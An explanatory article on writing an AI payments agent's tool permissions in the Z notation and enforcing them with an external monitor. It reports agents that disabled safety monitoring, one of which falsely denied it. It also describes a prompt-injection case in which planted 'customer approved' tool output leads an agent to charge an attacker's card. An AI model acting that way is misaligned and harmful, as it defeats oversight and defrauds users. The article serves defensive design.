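# Specifying an AI agent's tool permissions in the Z notation

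## The Z notation and the permissions of an AI agent

Z (pronounced "zed") is a notation for describing what a computer system must do, before anyone writes the program. A Z specification defines the data the system stores, the conditions that data must always satisfy, and the operations that may change it. An AI agent is a language model connected to functions that act on the world, such as sending an email or transferring money. The agent's permissions are the rules for which functions may run, with what arguments and in what circumstances. Companies often give an agent these rules in ordinary prose. Writing them in Z turns them into mathematical statements, which people can check for gaps and use to design a program that refuses forbidden requests.

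### Where Z came from

Bowen's *The Z Notation* traces Z to a paper on the meaning of data that the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial published in 1974. Abrial proposed the notation in 1977 with Steve Schuman and Bertrand Meyer. He then took it to Oxford University's Programming Research Group, where colleagues developed it through the 1980s, taught it to industry and used it with IBM to specify parts of CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. Mike Spivey's 1989 reference manual, with a second edition in 1992, became the working standard. An ISO standard followed in 2002. Its drafters had to give Z a formal semantics, and doing so revealed points in the notation that needed clarifying. Abrial had long since moved on to a successor, the B-method, and built tools for it, as *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) recounts.

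Z is typed set theory plus first-order predicate logic. "Typed" means that every value belongs to a declared set, so a program can catch a specification that compares an account with a sum of money. First-order logic supplies "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for every" and "there is". Z adds the schema, a named box that holds typed declarations and a predicate constraining them. Schemas can include other schemas, so large specifications can stay readable. The Z specification of the Tokeneer ID station, a system that guards the entrance to a secure enclave, declares 36 state variables for the station and 13 invariants, according to *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020).

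Z is much easier to read than to write. Bowen, who has taught an industrial course on the notation, estimates that a good software engineer can learn to read it after a few days' teaching and a week or two of practice, but needs months and arguably years to learn to write it well. This suits permissions fairly well, since one person may draft a policy that a security team, an auditor and several programmers all have to read.

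### Reading a schema

A counter with a maximum is enough to show most of the notation. Here is its state schema, the schema that lists the facts the system keeps:

```
┌─ Counter ─────────────────
│ value, max : ℕ
├───────────────────────────
│ value ≤ max
└───────────────────────────
```

The schema can be read aloud as "Counter has a value and a maximum, both natural numbers, and the value is at most the maximum." The colon means "is a member of", and ℕ is the set 0, 1, 2 and so on. The declarations are above the middle line and the predicate is below it. This predicate is an invariant because it must hold in every state the counter may be in.

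An operation schema relates the state before an operation, the inputs, the outputs and the state after. This one adds an amount to the counter and reports the new total:

```
┌─ Add ─────────────────────
│ ΔCounter
│ amount? : ℕ
│ total! : ℕ
├───────────────────────────
│ value + amount? ≤ max
│ value′ = value + amount?
│ max′ = max
│ total! = value′
└───────────────────────────
```

The first declaration, read "delta Counter", means that the state may change. It abbreviates two copies of Counter, one with unprimed names for the state before and one with primed names for the state after. This gives four variables (value, max, value′ and max′) and two invariants, value ≤ max and value′ ≤ max′. By convention, a name ending in a question mark is an input and a name ending in an exclamation mark is an output.

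The separate lines below the dividing line are joined by an implicit "and". In English, they read "the value plus the amount is at most the maximum; the value afterwards is the old value plus the amount; the maximum stays as it was; and the reported total is the value afterwards." The first line involves only the before-state and the input, so it states a precondition, the condition under which the operation has some permitted result. The other lines are postconditions, which must hold of the after-state and the outputs. With a maximum of 10 and a value of 7, an input of 2 gives a new value of 9 and an output of 9. An input of 5 has no permitted result, because no after-state satisfies all four lines.

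The Add schema is a statement that is true or false of a pair of states, so its equals signs express equality rather than assignment, and anything it does not constrain can take any value in the after-state. A programmer who reads "max′ = max" as an assignment may think it has no effect and leave it out, but Add would then permit an after-state in which the maximum had jumped to a million. In a specification of an agent's permissions, the same omission would let a tool raise its own limit.

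Deleting the opening line would change nothing, because the invariant on the after-state already rules out a value above the maximum. This is why some preconditions have to be calculated rather than read directly from the text.

An operation that only reads the counter starts with ΞCounter ("xi Counter") instead of ΔCounter. Ξ includes the same two copies of the state and requires every after-value to equal its before-value. The operation then needs only the declaration total! : ℕ and the predicate total! = value. The specification also needs an initial state, conventionally given by a schema that includes only the primed copy, Counter′, and sets value′ = 0. Together, these schemas describe a state machine, which *A Formal Analysis of the MimbleWimble Cryptocurrency Protocol* (2021) points out is not necessarily finite.

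Real permissions need sets, lists and lookup tables as well as numbers. These are the symbols that come up most:

| Symbol | Read aloud | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| [ACCOUNT] | "let ACCOUNT be a set" | Introduces a basic type without describing its members |
| x ∈ S, x ∉ S | "x is in S", "x is not in S" | Membership of a set |
| ℙ S | "the power set of S" | All the sets whose members come from S; open : ℙ ACCOUNT declares a set of accounts |
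| S ∪ T, S ∖ T | "S union T", "S without T" | Adding and removing members |
| # S | "the size of S" | The number of members of a finite set |
| x ↦ y | "x maps to y" | The pair of x and y, as one entry in a lookup table |
| f : X ⇸ Y | "f is a partial function from X to Y" | A lookup table with at most one Y for each X |
| dom f | "the domain of f" | Every X for which f has an entry |
| f ⊕ {x ↦ y} | "f overridden at x by y" | The same table as f, except that x now maps to y |
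| seq X | "sequences of X" | Finite lists of members of X, in order |
| ∧, ∨, ¬, ⇒ | "and", "or", "not", "implies" | The logical connectives |
| ∀ x : S • P | "for every x in S, P" | P holds of every member |
| ∃ x : S • P | "for some x in S, P" | P holds of at least one member |

### How an agent acts, and where a monitor stands

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes a host program that describes a set of functions, called tools, to the model. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request for the host to run a named function with given arguments, such as *transfer* with two account numbers and the amount 200. The host runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main bridge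 between a model's reasoning and its actions, with examples ranging from a calculator to a full desktop environment. It also covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models.

A monitor is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before the host runs it, when the call has not yet affected the bank account. The timing matters because, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) stresses, an agent's effects on the outside world may be irreversible, and noticing a bad transfer afterwards does not bring the money back. Some monitors can also rewrite a call or pass it to a person. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant pattern of defence.

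*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines a tool-using agent as a model that selects which functions to invoke, with what arguments and in what order. The paper's monitors read only the record of messages, tool calls and results, and neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. This makes Z a plausible fit, because the specification does not need a schema for the language model. The arguments of a tool call correspond to the inputs of an operation schema, the tool's result corresponds to its outputs, and the state holds the facts on which a permission depends.

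Those facts must come from a reliable source, though. If the monitor relied on the model for the running total of transfers, a mistaken or dishonest answer could let transfers exceed the cap. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from actual tool results and what the user has typed, never from the model's claims. For a payments agent, some facts, such as an account balance, should come from the bank's records rather than from the user. Facts from such systems of record make up the monitor's trusted state.

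### Why prose is not enough

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported two incidents in October 2026 in which its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. The other treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of Slack as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

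An instruction not to send messages doesn't specify which messages it covers or when it expires. People usually infer these details correctly from context. A model also infers them, but its mistakes may not cause a visible failure. *NOMOS* identifies a characteristic pattern in which the agent appears to complete the task but breaks the policy, and a permissive tool executes the offending call without returning an error.

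Agents also make forbidden calls in ordinary use, when no one is attacking them. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote policies in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and ran agents built on five Qwen models through the τ²-bench benchmark. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With a check before each call, they executed none. The zero was nearly guaranteed, because the same policy was used to check the calls and to count violations, so the 33 calls are the more informative result here.

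Suppose a payments agent may move money between accounts under the rule "transfer no more than 5,000 in a session". The rule allows a total of exactly 5,000, but it doesn't specify whether a transfer that the bank rejects counts toward the cap, whether a refund lowers the total, or what happens when two calls of 3,000 arrive together, each within the limit on its own. Whoever or whatever interprets the rule has to decide. A Z author has to declare a variable for the running total and state how each operation affects it, as Add does for the counter. The author can still choose wrongly, but a reviewer can see the choice in the specification and object to it, and the outcome no longer depends on how the model reads a sentence.

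### What people have used Z for in this area

In *Structuring a Z Specification to Provide a Formal Framework*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) used Z to define agency and autonomy, wanting to end what they called the "terminological chaos" around these terms. They built up the definitions by including one schema in the next. An object has attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, a desire or preference from which it can generate its own goals. A cup becomes an agent when somebody uses it to store coffee, because it then serves that person's goal, but it is never autonomous. A robot that stops fitting tyres to recharge its batteries may be autonomous.

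The framework's specification was checked with fuzz, a type-checker for Z, so the definitions are at least well formed. Its closest equivalent to a permission is the predicate that an object's actions in a given environment lie within its capabilities. This describes what the object *can* do, and the framework has no way to mark an action as possible but forbidden, which is the case permissions exist to handle. The framework also represents an agent's choice of action as a mathematical function of its goals, perceptions and environment, and nobody can write that function in a useful form for a trained language model.

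Access control comes much nearer. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), a US standard, gives people permissions through roles such as cashier or supervisor, and it states outright that the notation for its functions "is a subset of the Z notation", changed only in how it lays out a schema. Its AddUser command has the same shape as Add above: the new user must not already be in the set USERS, and afterwards the set is USERS ∪ {user}. The function that decides whether someone may do something, CheckAccess, comes down to one line:

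```
result = (∃ r : ROLES • r ∈ session_roles(session)
                      ∧ ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA)
```

The result is true exactly when some role is active in this session and the permission table PA grants that role this operation on this object. This permission rule is written in something close to Z, and a program can evaluate it on every request. However, it doesn't account for amounts or for what the session has already done. A role that may transfer from an account may transfer any sum, any number of times, unless the implementer defines a separate operation for every sum. Enforcing a session cap requires more state than this standard keeps.

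The standard limits "user" to human beings "for simplicity reasons", but notes that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Despite its formal notation, the standard also contains a slip that a type-checker would report: the reference model names the set of objects OBS, but CheckAccess refers to OBJS. Liu and Stoller published a simplified and corrected version of the specification in *Role-Based Access Control*, having made the corrections while working out how to derive efficient programs from it.

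*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) uses Z to specify fund transfers at an online bank. An AI system drafted the schemas, and people reviewed and lightly edited them, finding omissions in the draft. Each schema for a successful transfer has a companion for insufficient funds, which uses Ξ to make "nothing changes" an explicit part of the contract. The paper recommends Z as an internal representation that users are not expected to read or write. It covers the design of the bank's software but does not address what an agent may ask that software to do.

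None of this work enforced anything on a running agent whose behaviour comes from training. This leaves open whether an author can capture the intended rule for an agent's tools in a schema's typed state and predicates, and whether a program can then decide, for each call, if the rule holds. Z does not guarantee that a program can do this. Bowen notes that Z is not executable in general, since a predicate can describe a result without giving a way to find it. Few people have used Z for this purpose, so most of the evidence comes from systems of 2025 and 2026 that enforce the same kind of conditions in other languages, including Lean. Their results apply to Z only to the extent that the conditions match, and their tools and proofs do not carry over to a Z specification.

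## Choosing the state and writing a schema for each tool

The payments agent works for one client of a bank, for the length of one session. It has two tools: one moves money between accounts and the other looks up a balance. The specification begins with two basic types and a constant:

```
[ACCOUNT, CLIENT]

│ client : CLIENT
```

ACCOUNT is the set of the bank's accounts and CLIENT is the set of its clients. A declaration beside a bare vertical line, outside any box, introduces a constant. This constant is the client who logged in, and it keeps one value throughout the session. The state schema comes next:

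```
┌─ Bank ────────────────────────────
│ balance : ACCOUNT → ℕ
│ owner : ACCOUNT → CLIENT
│ spent : ℕ
├───────────────────────────────────
│ spent ≤ 5000
└───────────────────────────────────
```

The arrow → declares a total function, a lookup table with exactly one entry for every member of the set on its left. Every account therefore has one balance and one owner, which rules out joint accounts. A bank that has joint accounts would declare owner : ACCOUNT → ℙ CLIENT instead. The number *spent* is the total the agent has transferred in this session, in whole units of the currency. A session starts with *spent* at 0 and the balances and owners the bank has on record.

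This is the operation schema for the transfer tool:

```
┌─ Transfer ────────────────────────────────────────────
│ ΔBank
│ from?, to? : ACCOUNT
│ amount? : ℕ
├───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
│ owner(from?) = client
│ balance′ = balance ⊕ {from? ↦ balance(from?) − amount?,
│                       to? ↦ balance(to?) + amount?}
│ spent′ = spent + amount?
│ owner′ = owner
└───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
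```

The first predicate requires the source account to belong to the client. The second subtracts the amount from the source account, adds it to the destination account and leaves all other balances unchanged. The last two add the amount to the running total and keep each account's owner unchanged. If the client's current account holds 900, a shop's account holds 50 and the agent has already spent 4,000, a transfer of 200 to the shop leaves 700 in the client's account, 250 in the shop's and a running total of 4,200.

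The schema states only one precondition explicitly. No line requires the source account to hold enough money, for example. The schema does imply some conditions of this kind, which the next section derives.

The balance tool needs only a short schema:

```
┌─ BalanceEnquiry ──────────────────
│ ΞBank
│ account? : ACCOUNT
│ available! : ℕ
├───────────────────────────────────
│ owner(account?) = client
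│ available! = balance(account?)
└───────────────────────────────────
```

A read-only tool still needs a permission rule, because ΞBank only forbids changes to the state. Without the ownership line, the agent could look up any client's balance.

### Success and refusal

Transfer describes only the calls that succeed. Spivey's reference manual points out the same gap in its introductory example, a book of birthdays. The schema for adding a birthday gives no result for a name that is already in the book, so a program that meets the specification might ignore the entry, or start to display rubbish, or work for months and then lose the birthday of "a rich and elderly relation". The manual fills the gap with an extra output, *result!*, and a small schema for each outcome. The payments agent can use the same pattern:

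```
REPORT ::= ok | notOwner

┌─ Success ─────────────────────────
│ result! : REPORT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ result! = ok
└───────────────────────────────────

┌─ NotOwner ────────────────────────
│ ΞBank
│ from? : ACCOUNT
│ result! : REPORT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ owner(from?) ≠ client
│ result! = notOwner
└───────────────────────────────────
```

The top line defines REPORT as a set with two members, and the author adds a member for each further reason to refuse a call. Success accompanies Transfer when the transfer goes through. NotOwner describes a call that the monitor refuses because the source account belongs to someone else.

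These lines settle two questions the prose rule left open. A refused transfer doesn't count toward the cap, because ΞBank leaves *spent* unchanged. A schema for a transfer that the bank itself rejects would also begin with ΞBank. Refunds don't restore the cap, because no schema lowers *spent*. An author who wants refunds to restore it has to write a schema that subtracts them from *spent*, which a reviewer will see.

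The reason in *result!* is mainly for the model. *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol standard, separates malformed requests from failures such as a broken business rule. It recommends passing the latter to the model so that it can correct the call. For *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026), Caldeira built a demonstration bank with two versions of a transfer tool. Both refused a transfer of 12,500 that lacked a compliance code. One returned only "transfer rejected", which doesn't distinguish a missing argument from a lack of funds, and the program running the agent made no second attempt. The other named the missing argument, and the agent copied the code from the user's prompt and made a second call, which succeeded. Caldeira deliberately withheld the code from the first call, so the demonstration shows how a model can recover but doesn't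 measure how often models do.

### Which facts belong in the state

The specification should rely only on trusted state, from sources that the model cannot write to. For the payments agent, the candidates look like this:

| Fact | Where the monitor can read it | Place in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| How much an account holds | The bank's ledger | *balance* |
| Who owns an account | The bank's register of accounts | *owner* |
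| Who the client is | The login | *client* |
| How much the agent has transferred | The monitor's own journal of transfers and their outcomes | *spent* |
| Whether the client agreed to this payment | A confirmation screen that the model doesn't control | None, unless such a screen exists |
| Whether the payment is for rent | Only the model's explanation, or text in somebody's message | None |

Z does not enforce this choice because it has no way to mark where a value comes from. An author could declare a set of payments the client has agreed to and require every transfer to be in it. If the monitor filled that set from the model's messages, the agent could meet the condition by writing that the client had agreed, even though the schema would look rigorous.

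Declaring a value as an input, which Z marks with a question mark, can introduce the same mistake. If Transfer took the client's identity as an input, *client?*, the model could supply the name of any account's owner, and the ownership line would hold for that account. Declaring *client* as a constant keeps it out of the tool call's arguments.

Sankar and colleagues apply a strict rule of this kind in LeanGuard, their monitor whose policies are written in Lean. The host program intercepts each tool call and treats it as untrusted data. A business-specific adapter then takes a snapshot of the authoritative database, checks the arguments and derives the facts the policy needs. The policy may use these facts and the monitor's journal of earlier events. Neither text inside a tool's output nor a statement by the model that the customer agreed ever counts as evidence.

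The LeanGuard example is an exchange at an online shop. An attacker has planted a claim in one tool's output that the customer has already approved the exchange. Without LeanGuard, the agent bills the price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange on a trusted screen.

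The rule requires trusting the adapter and whatever produces the confirmations, instead of the model. LeanGuard's guarantee assumes that the adapter reports the database faithfully and that every consequential call passes through the monitor. It doesn't cover how an ordinary conversation becomes a record of consent. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen, and its errors could put false consent into the evidence, so a bank that copied the design would need a real screen.

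*ToolGate* (2026) also gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition over a typed state, but it writes validated tool outputs and intermediate results of the agent's reasoning into that state. A tool's postcondition checks the structure, types and consistency of an output before the output updates the state. This is a sensible way to track what an agent has learned but a risky basis for permissions, because an email containing the sentence "the client has approved this payment" can be a well-formed output of an email tool. The gate in *NOMOS*, which accepts tool results as facts, needs care for the same reason. Who could have written a value matters more than whether it came from a tool. A balance returned by the bank's own interface can go into the state because only the bank can write to its ledger, but a balance mentioned in an email cannot, since anyone can send the client an email.

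*spent* needs the most care of the four facts because it depends on what counts as a session. The Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a tool server cannot use the connection to work out which calls belong together. The protocol's guidance recommends that the server issue an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back with each later call. If a monitor kept one running total per identifier, the agent could request a new identifier and start again from 0, so the total has to belong to the login that supplies *client*. For servers that authenticate their callers, the guidance also treats the identifier as only a name and recommends checking the caller's authorization on every call.

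Account balances can change while the agent is working, because other people pay into and out of the accounts, so the monitor needs a fresh reading before each decision. LeanGuard labels each snapshot with a digest of the data on which the authorization depends, so that any later change to that data can be detected.

### What the types catch

A type checker examines a Z specification before any agent runs. *The fuzz Manual* (Spivey, 2000) shows how one checker, fuzz, handles the specification of a club that has a set of members and a president. The specification contains *president ⊆ members*, "the president is a subset of the members", and fuzz reports that the left side has type PERSON where a set is required. The correct symbol is ∈. Fuzz also rejects *members ∪ new?*, which tries to unite a set with a person; the correct form is *members ∪ {new?}*. In the payments specification, fuzz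 would reject *owner(amount?)*, because *owner* takes an account and *amount?* is a number, and *owner(from?) = from?*, because it equates a client with an account.

However, a type checker also misses many errors, because types in Z are coarser than declarations. The declaration *amount? : ℕ* gives *amount?* the type ℤ, the integers, and adds the predicate *amount? ≥ 0*, because ℕ is a set but not a type. Similarly, the function *balance* has the type ℙ (ACCOUNT × ℤ), which covers any set of pairs of an account and an integer. The type checker doesn't try to prove the predicates that every account appears exactly once and that no balance is negative.

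The type checker accepts −200 as an amount, and only the predicate *amount? ≥ 0*, which is implied by declaring *amount? : ℕ*, rules it out. Suppose the declaration were *amount? : ℤ* instead. The agent has already spent 200 and requests a transfer of −200 from the client's account to a stranger's account that holds 300. The ownership condition holds because the source account is the client's. The client's balance rises by 200, the stranger's falls to 100, and *spent* drops to 0. The agent has taken money from an account it has no right to touch and regained room under the cap. With ℕ in the declaration, this call has no permitted result. But a programmer who translates ℕ into a programming language's ordinary integer type drops the predicate, so the monitor has to test the sign explicitly.

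The checker misses other mistakes too. If the author swaps *from?* and *to?* in the balance line, every transfer runs backwards, and the checker reports nothing because both are accounts. It also accepts a comparison between a cap in whole euros and an amount in cents. Small numerical mismatches like this occur in practice. Sankar and colleagues attribute 72 of the calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench to adapter faults over the precision of prices.

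Ordinary tools already come with a check on their arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, each tool has a JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the form that its arguments must take. (A JSON Schema is not a schema in Z's sense.) The validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, checks that every required field is present, that no undeclared field appears, that each value has the declared type, that numbers lie within any stated bounds, and that strings respect any stated limits on length, pattern or permitted values. This check runs on every call, and a minimum of 0 excludes −200, which Z's type checker would not reject.

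A JSON Schema can also contain conditions. The stricter of Caldeira's two tools requires a compliance code when the amount is above 10,000. The code is a constant in the JSON Schema itself, so the check shows that the string is correct but not that anybody approved the payment. Caldeira acknowledges this and recommends that a real bank verify the approval on its server.

What JSON Schema lacks is state. It applies to the arguments of one call and has no access to balances, owners or earlier calls. With a maximum of 5,000 on the amount, an agent could still make ten transfers of 5,000. Caldeira's demonstration leaves insufficient funds to the ledger, the only component that knows the balance. The three kinds of check compare as follows:

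| Mistake | Z type checker, on the specification | JSON Schema, on each call | Predicates of Transfer and Bank, on each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account where a number belongs | Caught | Caught | Assume correct types |
| A client's identifier where an account belongs | Caught | Caught only if the two have different formats | Assume correct types |
| A negative amount | Missed | Caught if the tool sets a minimum | Caught |
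| Somebody else's account as the source | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A session total above 5,000 | Missed | Missed | Caught, through the invariant |
| *from?* and *to?* swapped by the author | Missed | Missed | Missed, because the predicate is the mistake |

The monitor must convert the text in a tool call into values of the right types before it can apply the predicates. The model sends a string such as "ACC1001", while the specification uses a member of ACCOUNT. If "acc-1001" is another way of writing the same account number, the monitor must map both strings to one account, and it must reject any string that names no account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this step, which it calls canonicalizing, among those that should be applied to arguments before a tool runs.

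A harder problem, also described in the same paper, is that a call can pass every type check and still violate the purpose of the task. The paper's example is an email whose body contains customer data from a different task. The equivalent for the payments agent is a transfer of 200, well under the cap, from the client's own account to a fraudster, which satisfies every line of Transfer. If the bank keeps a set of approved payees, the schema could require the destination to be in it, which would stop many of these payments. But that still wouldn't establish that the payee is the one the client had in mind, because no system of record contains that fact.

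### What a tool may change

The last line of Transfer, *owner′ = owner*, looks like the least important. Suppose an author deletes it. Take a bank with three accounts, where the client is Mira:

```
owner  = {current ↦ mira, savings ↦ mira, shop ↦ tom}
owner′ = {current ↦ mira, savings ↦ mira, shop ↦ mira}
```

Mira's agent transfers 1 from her current account to the shop. The shortened schema permits an after-state in which the shop's account belongs to Mira, because every remaining line is still true. On the next call, *owner(shop) = client* holds, so the agent may draw on Tom's money. The shortened schema also permits an after-state that gives Mira every account in the bank. As with the counter's maximum, only the declaration and the invariant restrict a variable that the schema leaves out, and the invariant of Bank concerns only *spent*. The type checker reports no error, because ΔBank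 declares *owner′* whether or not the author uses it.

An operation schema's preconditions limit which calls the agent may make, and its postconditions limit what the tool's code may do in response. A bank's transfer function is unlikely to reassign accounts by accident. But without the line that rules this out, a faulty or tampered tool that did reassign them would still meet its specification, so testing it against that specification would not reveal the problem.

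The frame problem is the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. *State-Based Specification*, a textbook chapter on Z, handles it in its own schema for transferring funds with a block marked "unchanged part". One line in the block requires every account other than the two in the transfer to keep its balance, and another requires the set of accounts to stay the same. In the payments example, ⊕ keeps the other balances the same, so the schema doesn't need the first line, which a writer could forget.

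Spivey's reference manual has a database with a backup copy, where the schema for updating a page ends with *backup′ = backup*. Without that line, an update could corrupt the backup, and nobody would notice until they tried to restore it. In the manual's birthday book, the schema for adding a birthday needs no line for the set of known names, because the state invariant requires that set to be exactly the names in the table of birthdays. Once the schema fixes the new table, the invariant fixes the new set. A reviewer can therefore check, for each variable in the state schema, whether every operation either has a line for it or leaves the invariant to determine it.

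The author has to repeat this review whenever the state grows. If the author adds a daily limit to Bank, Transfer will leave the new limit unconstrained until someone adds a line to fix its value. BalanceEnquiry and NotOwner need no edits, because Ξ keeps every state variable unchanged, including new ones. Splitting the state into smaller schemas gives some of the same protection to operations that change the state. If *owner* were in a separate schema called Register, Transfer could include ΞRegister, which would also keep any variables later added to Register unchanged.

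Writing Ξ in a specification requires a tool to be read-only, but the tool may not meet that requirement. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a tool's declared interface can stop matching what its code does. It recommends verifying what each tool can actually do, tying its policy entry to a particular version of the tool, and checking the policy again when the tool changes. A Z author should do the same before relying on ΞBank for the balance tool, since the schema would become false if the bank started charging a fee for each enquiry.

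### How much of the result to fix

A postcondition can permit more than one result. Suppose the bank returns a confirmation number after each transfer. The author introduces a basic type CONFIRMATION and adds the output *confirmation! : CONFIRMATION* to Transfer. With no predicate about it, any number will do, including the one that the bank issued for yesterday's payment. If the number has to be new, the state must also keep the set of numbers already used, *issued : ℙ CONFIRMATION*, and Transfer needs two more lines:

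```
confirmation! ∉ issued
issued′ = issued ∪ {confirmation!}
```

The bank can still choose any unused number. The author could also require each number to be one more than the last, but that wouldn't restrict the agent any further, and the specification would become false as soon as the bank changed its numbering.

The balance line rightly fixes each new balance exactly, but there is a case for a looser condition on *spent*. The condition *spent′ ≥ spent + amount?* lets the tool count a fee toward the cap as well as the amount. The tool might also count too much and stop the agent early, which is annoying but safe. With ≤ in place of ≥, the tool could leave *spent* at 0 after every transfer, and the cap would never apply.

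A refusal schema can also allow more than its writer intended. The library example in *State-Based Specification* has a single error schema for borrowing a book. It lists four possible causes joined by "or", such as an unknown member or a member with too many loans, and requires only that *result!* be one of four error messages, without linking each message to its cause. A system that told an unknown member "loan limit exceeded" would satisfy the schema. For an AI agent this would be worse than a refusal with no explanation, because the model would act on the wrong reason. NotOwner avoids the problem by covering one cause and specifying one report.

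The confirmation number causes a similar problem. When the author joins Transfer and NotOwner with "or" to describe the whole tool, *confirmation!* becomes an output in both cases. NotOwner doesn't constrain it, so a refused transfer may return a confirmation number, and the agent may tell the client that the payment went through. The author can prevent this by reserving one value, *none*, and requiring *confirmation! = none* in every refusal and *confirmation! ≠ none* in Transfer.

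## Working out when a call is allowed

Besides the ownership line, Transfer has unstated limits, because for many calls no after-state could satisfy all of its lines. A short calculation turns these limits into conditions a monitor can test.

Z writes the precondition of an operation as *pre Op*. It holds of a before-state and inputs exactly when some after-state and outputs satisfy *Op*. Transfer has no outputs, so its precondition is

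```
pre Transfer  =  ∃ Bank′ • Transfer
```

or "there is an after-state for which Transfer holds". Once the calculation has removed the primed variables, what remains is a condition on the balances, the owners, the running total and the arguments of the call. The monitor knows all of these before the tool runs.

### The calculation, line by line

The main tool is the one-point rule, which Woodcock and Davies, in *Using Z*, a textbook on the notation, state as an equivalence:

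```
(∃ x : S • P ∧ x = t)   ⇔   t ∈ S ∧ P[t/x]
```

P[t/x] is P with x replaced by t, and the rule applies only if x does not occur in t. When an equation gives the value of x, it is enough to substitute that value and check that it belongs to S. In one of the textbook's examples, "there is an n in ℕ with 6 + n = 4 and n = −2" becomes "−2 ∈ ℕ and 6 − 2 = 4". This is false because −2 is not a natural number, even though the arithmetic is right. The membership check is easy to forget, and it produces two of the three hidden conditions in Transfer.

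Writing out Bank′ gives:

```
∃ balance′ : ACCOUNT → ℕ; owner′ : ACCOUNT → CLIENT; spent′ : ℕ •
    spent′ ≤ 5000
  ∧ owner(from?) = client
  ∧ balance′ = balance ⊕ {from? ↦ balance(from?) − amount?,
                          to? ↦ balance(to?) + amount?}
  ∧ spent′ = spent + amount?
  ∧ owner′ = owner
```

Each of the three primed variables has an equation, so the rule applies three times.

Replacing *owner′* with *owner* leaves the condition that *owner* is a table from accounts to clients. Bank already guarantees this, so the step adds no new constraint.

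If we replace *spent′* with *spent + amount?*, the invariant on the after-state becomes *spent + amount? ≤ 5000*. This is the session cap, which is not written in any line of Transfer.

Replacing *balance′* leaves the condition that the new table belongs to ACCOUNT → ℕ, meaning that every account has exactly one balance and no balance is negative. If the two accounts differ, the destination's balance cannot fall, so only the source's balance could become negative. Preventing that requires *amount? ≤ balance(from?)*.

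If the two accounts are the same, the braces contain two entries for one account. For a transfer of 200 from a current account holding 900 to itself, the entries are *current ↦ 700* and *current ↦ 1100*. The operator ⊕ puts both into the table, which then has two balances for one account and is no longer a function. The two entries are the same only when the amount is 0.

The full precondition, for a valid before-state and inputs of the declared kinds, is therefore:

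```
pre Transfer  ⇔    owner(from?) = client
                 ∧ amount? ≤ balance(from?)
                 ∧ spent + amount? ≤ 5000
                 ∧ (from? ≠ to? ∨ amount? = 0)
```

The last condition matters because a program that reads both balances before it writes either would store 700, then overwrite it with 1,100, leaving Mira 200 richer. If payments of 0 aren't needed, *amount?* can be declared as *amount? : ℕ₁*, the natural numbers from 1 upwards, and the condition simplifies to *from? ≠ to?*.

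Suppose the source account holds 8,000, the running total is 4,000 and the agent asks to send 2,000 to the shop. The account belongs to Mira and holds enough money, but the transfer would raise the total to 6,000, above the limit of 5,000. No after-state satisfies Transfer, so the monitor should refuse the call. The agent can still send at most 1,000.

Two of the conditions depend on text outside Transfer. If the bank introduces overdrafts and the author changes *balance* to ACCOUNT → ℤ, the funds condition disappears from the precondition, even though Transfer itself is unchanged. Preconditions therefore need recalculating whenever the state schema changes. Woodcock and Davies give a similar case, a car park whose state is a count of cars. The exit operation has the single line *count′ = count − 1*, and the calculation shows that it also needs a count above 0. The count could be 0 when a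 car leaves if that car entered unobserved.

Another limit is that *pre* guarantees that a permitted result exists but not that the tool will produce it. The looser line *spent′ ≥ spent + amount?* from the previous section, which allows for fees, leaves the precondition unchanged because the fee could be 0. With 4,900 already spent, a transfer of 100 therefore passes the check, but it breaks the cap if the bank charges a fee of 2. *Abstract specification in Object-Z and CSP* (Smith and Derrick, 2002) calls an output *angelic* if the component receiving it can steer the choice toward a value it accepts, and *demonic* if it cannot. A bank doesn't set its fees to suit an agent's cap, so the specification should treat the fee as demonic and leave room for the largest one possible.

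### Why a precondition is not yet a prohibition

Under the usual reading of Z, called the contract reading, the specification does not rule out the transfer of 2,000. Woodcock and Davies explain that an operation behaves as specified within its precondition, and that outside it "anything may happen". If the agent requests 2,000 with 4,000 already spent, the tool meets the specification whether it refuses, pays, crashes or empties the account. The lost birthday in Spivey's birthday book comes from the same reading.

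The textbook defines "anything" precisely by adding an extra value ⊥, "bottom", for an undefined outcome such as a run-time error, and pairing every input outside the precondition with every possible result, including ⊥. In its example, an operation on four letters has four input–result pairs and is defined for two of the letters. Filling in the rest adds fifteen pairs that the author did not write.

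Smith and Derrick explain that the contract reading developed mainly for sequential systems, which perform their operations in a particular order. In such a system, the programmer who writes a call can make sure that its precondition holds. An agent's calls come from a language model, so this reading leaves the model responsible for checking the precondition, even though the bank installs a monitor because it can't rely on the model to do that.

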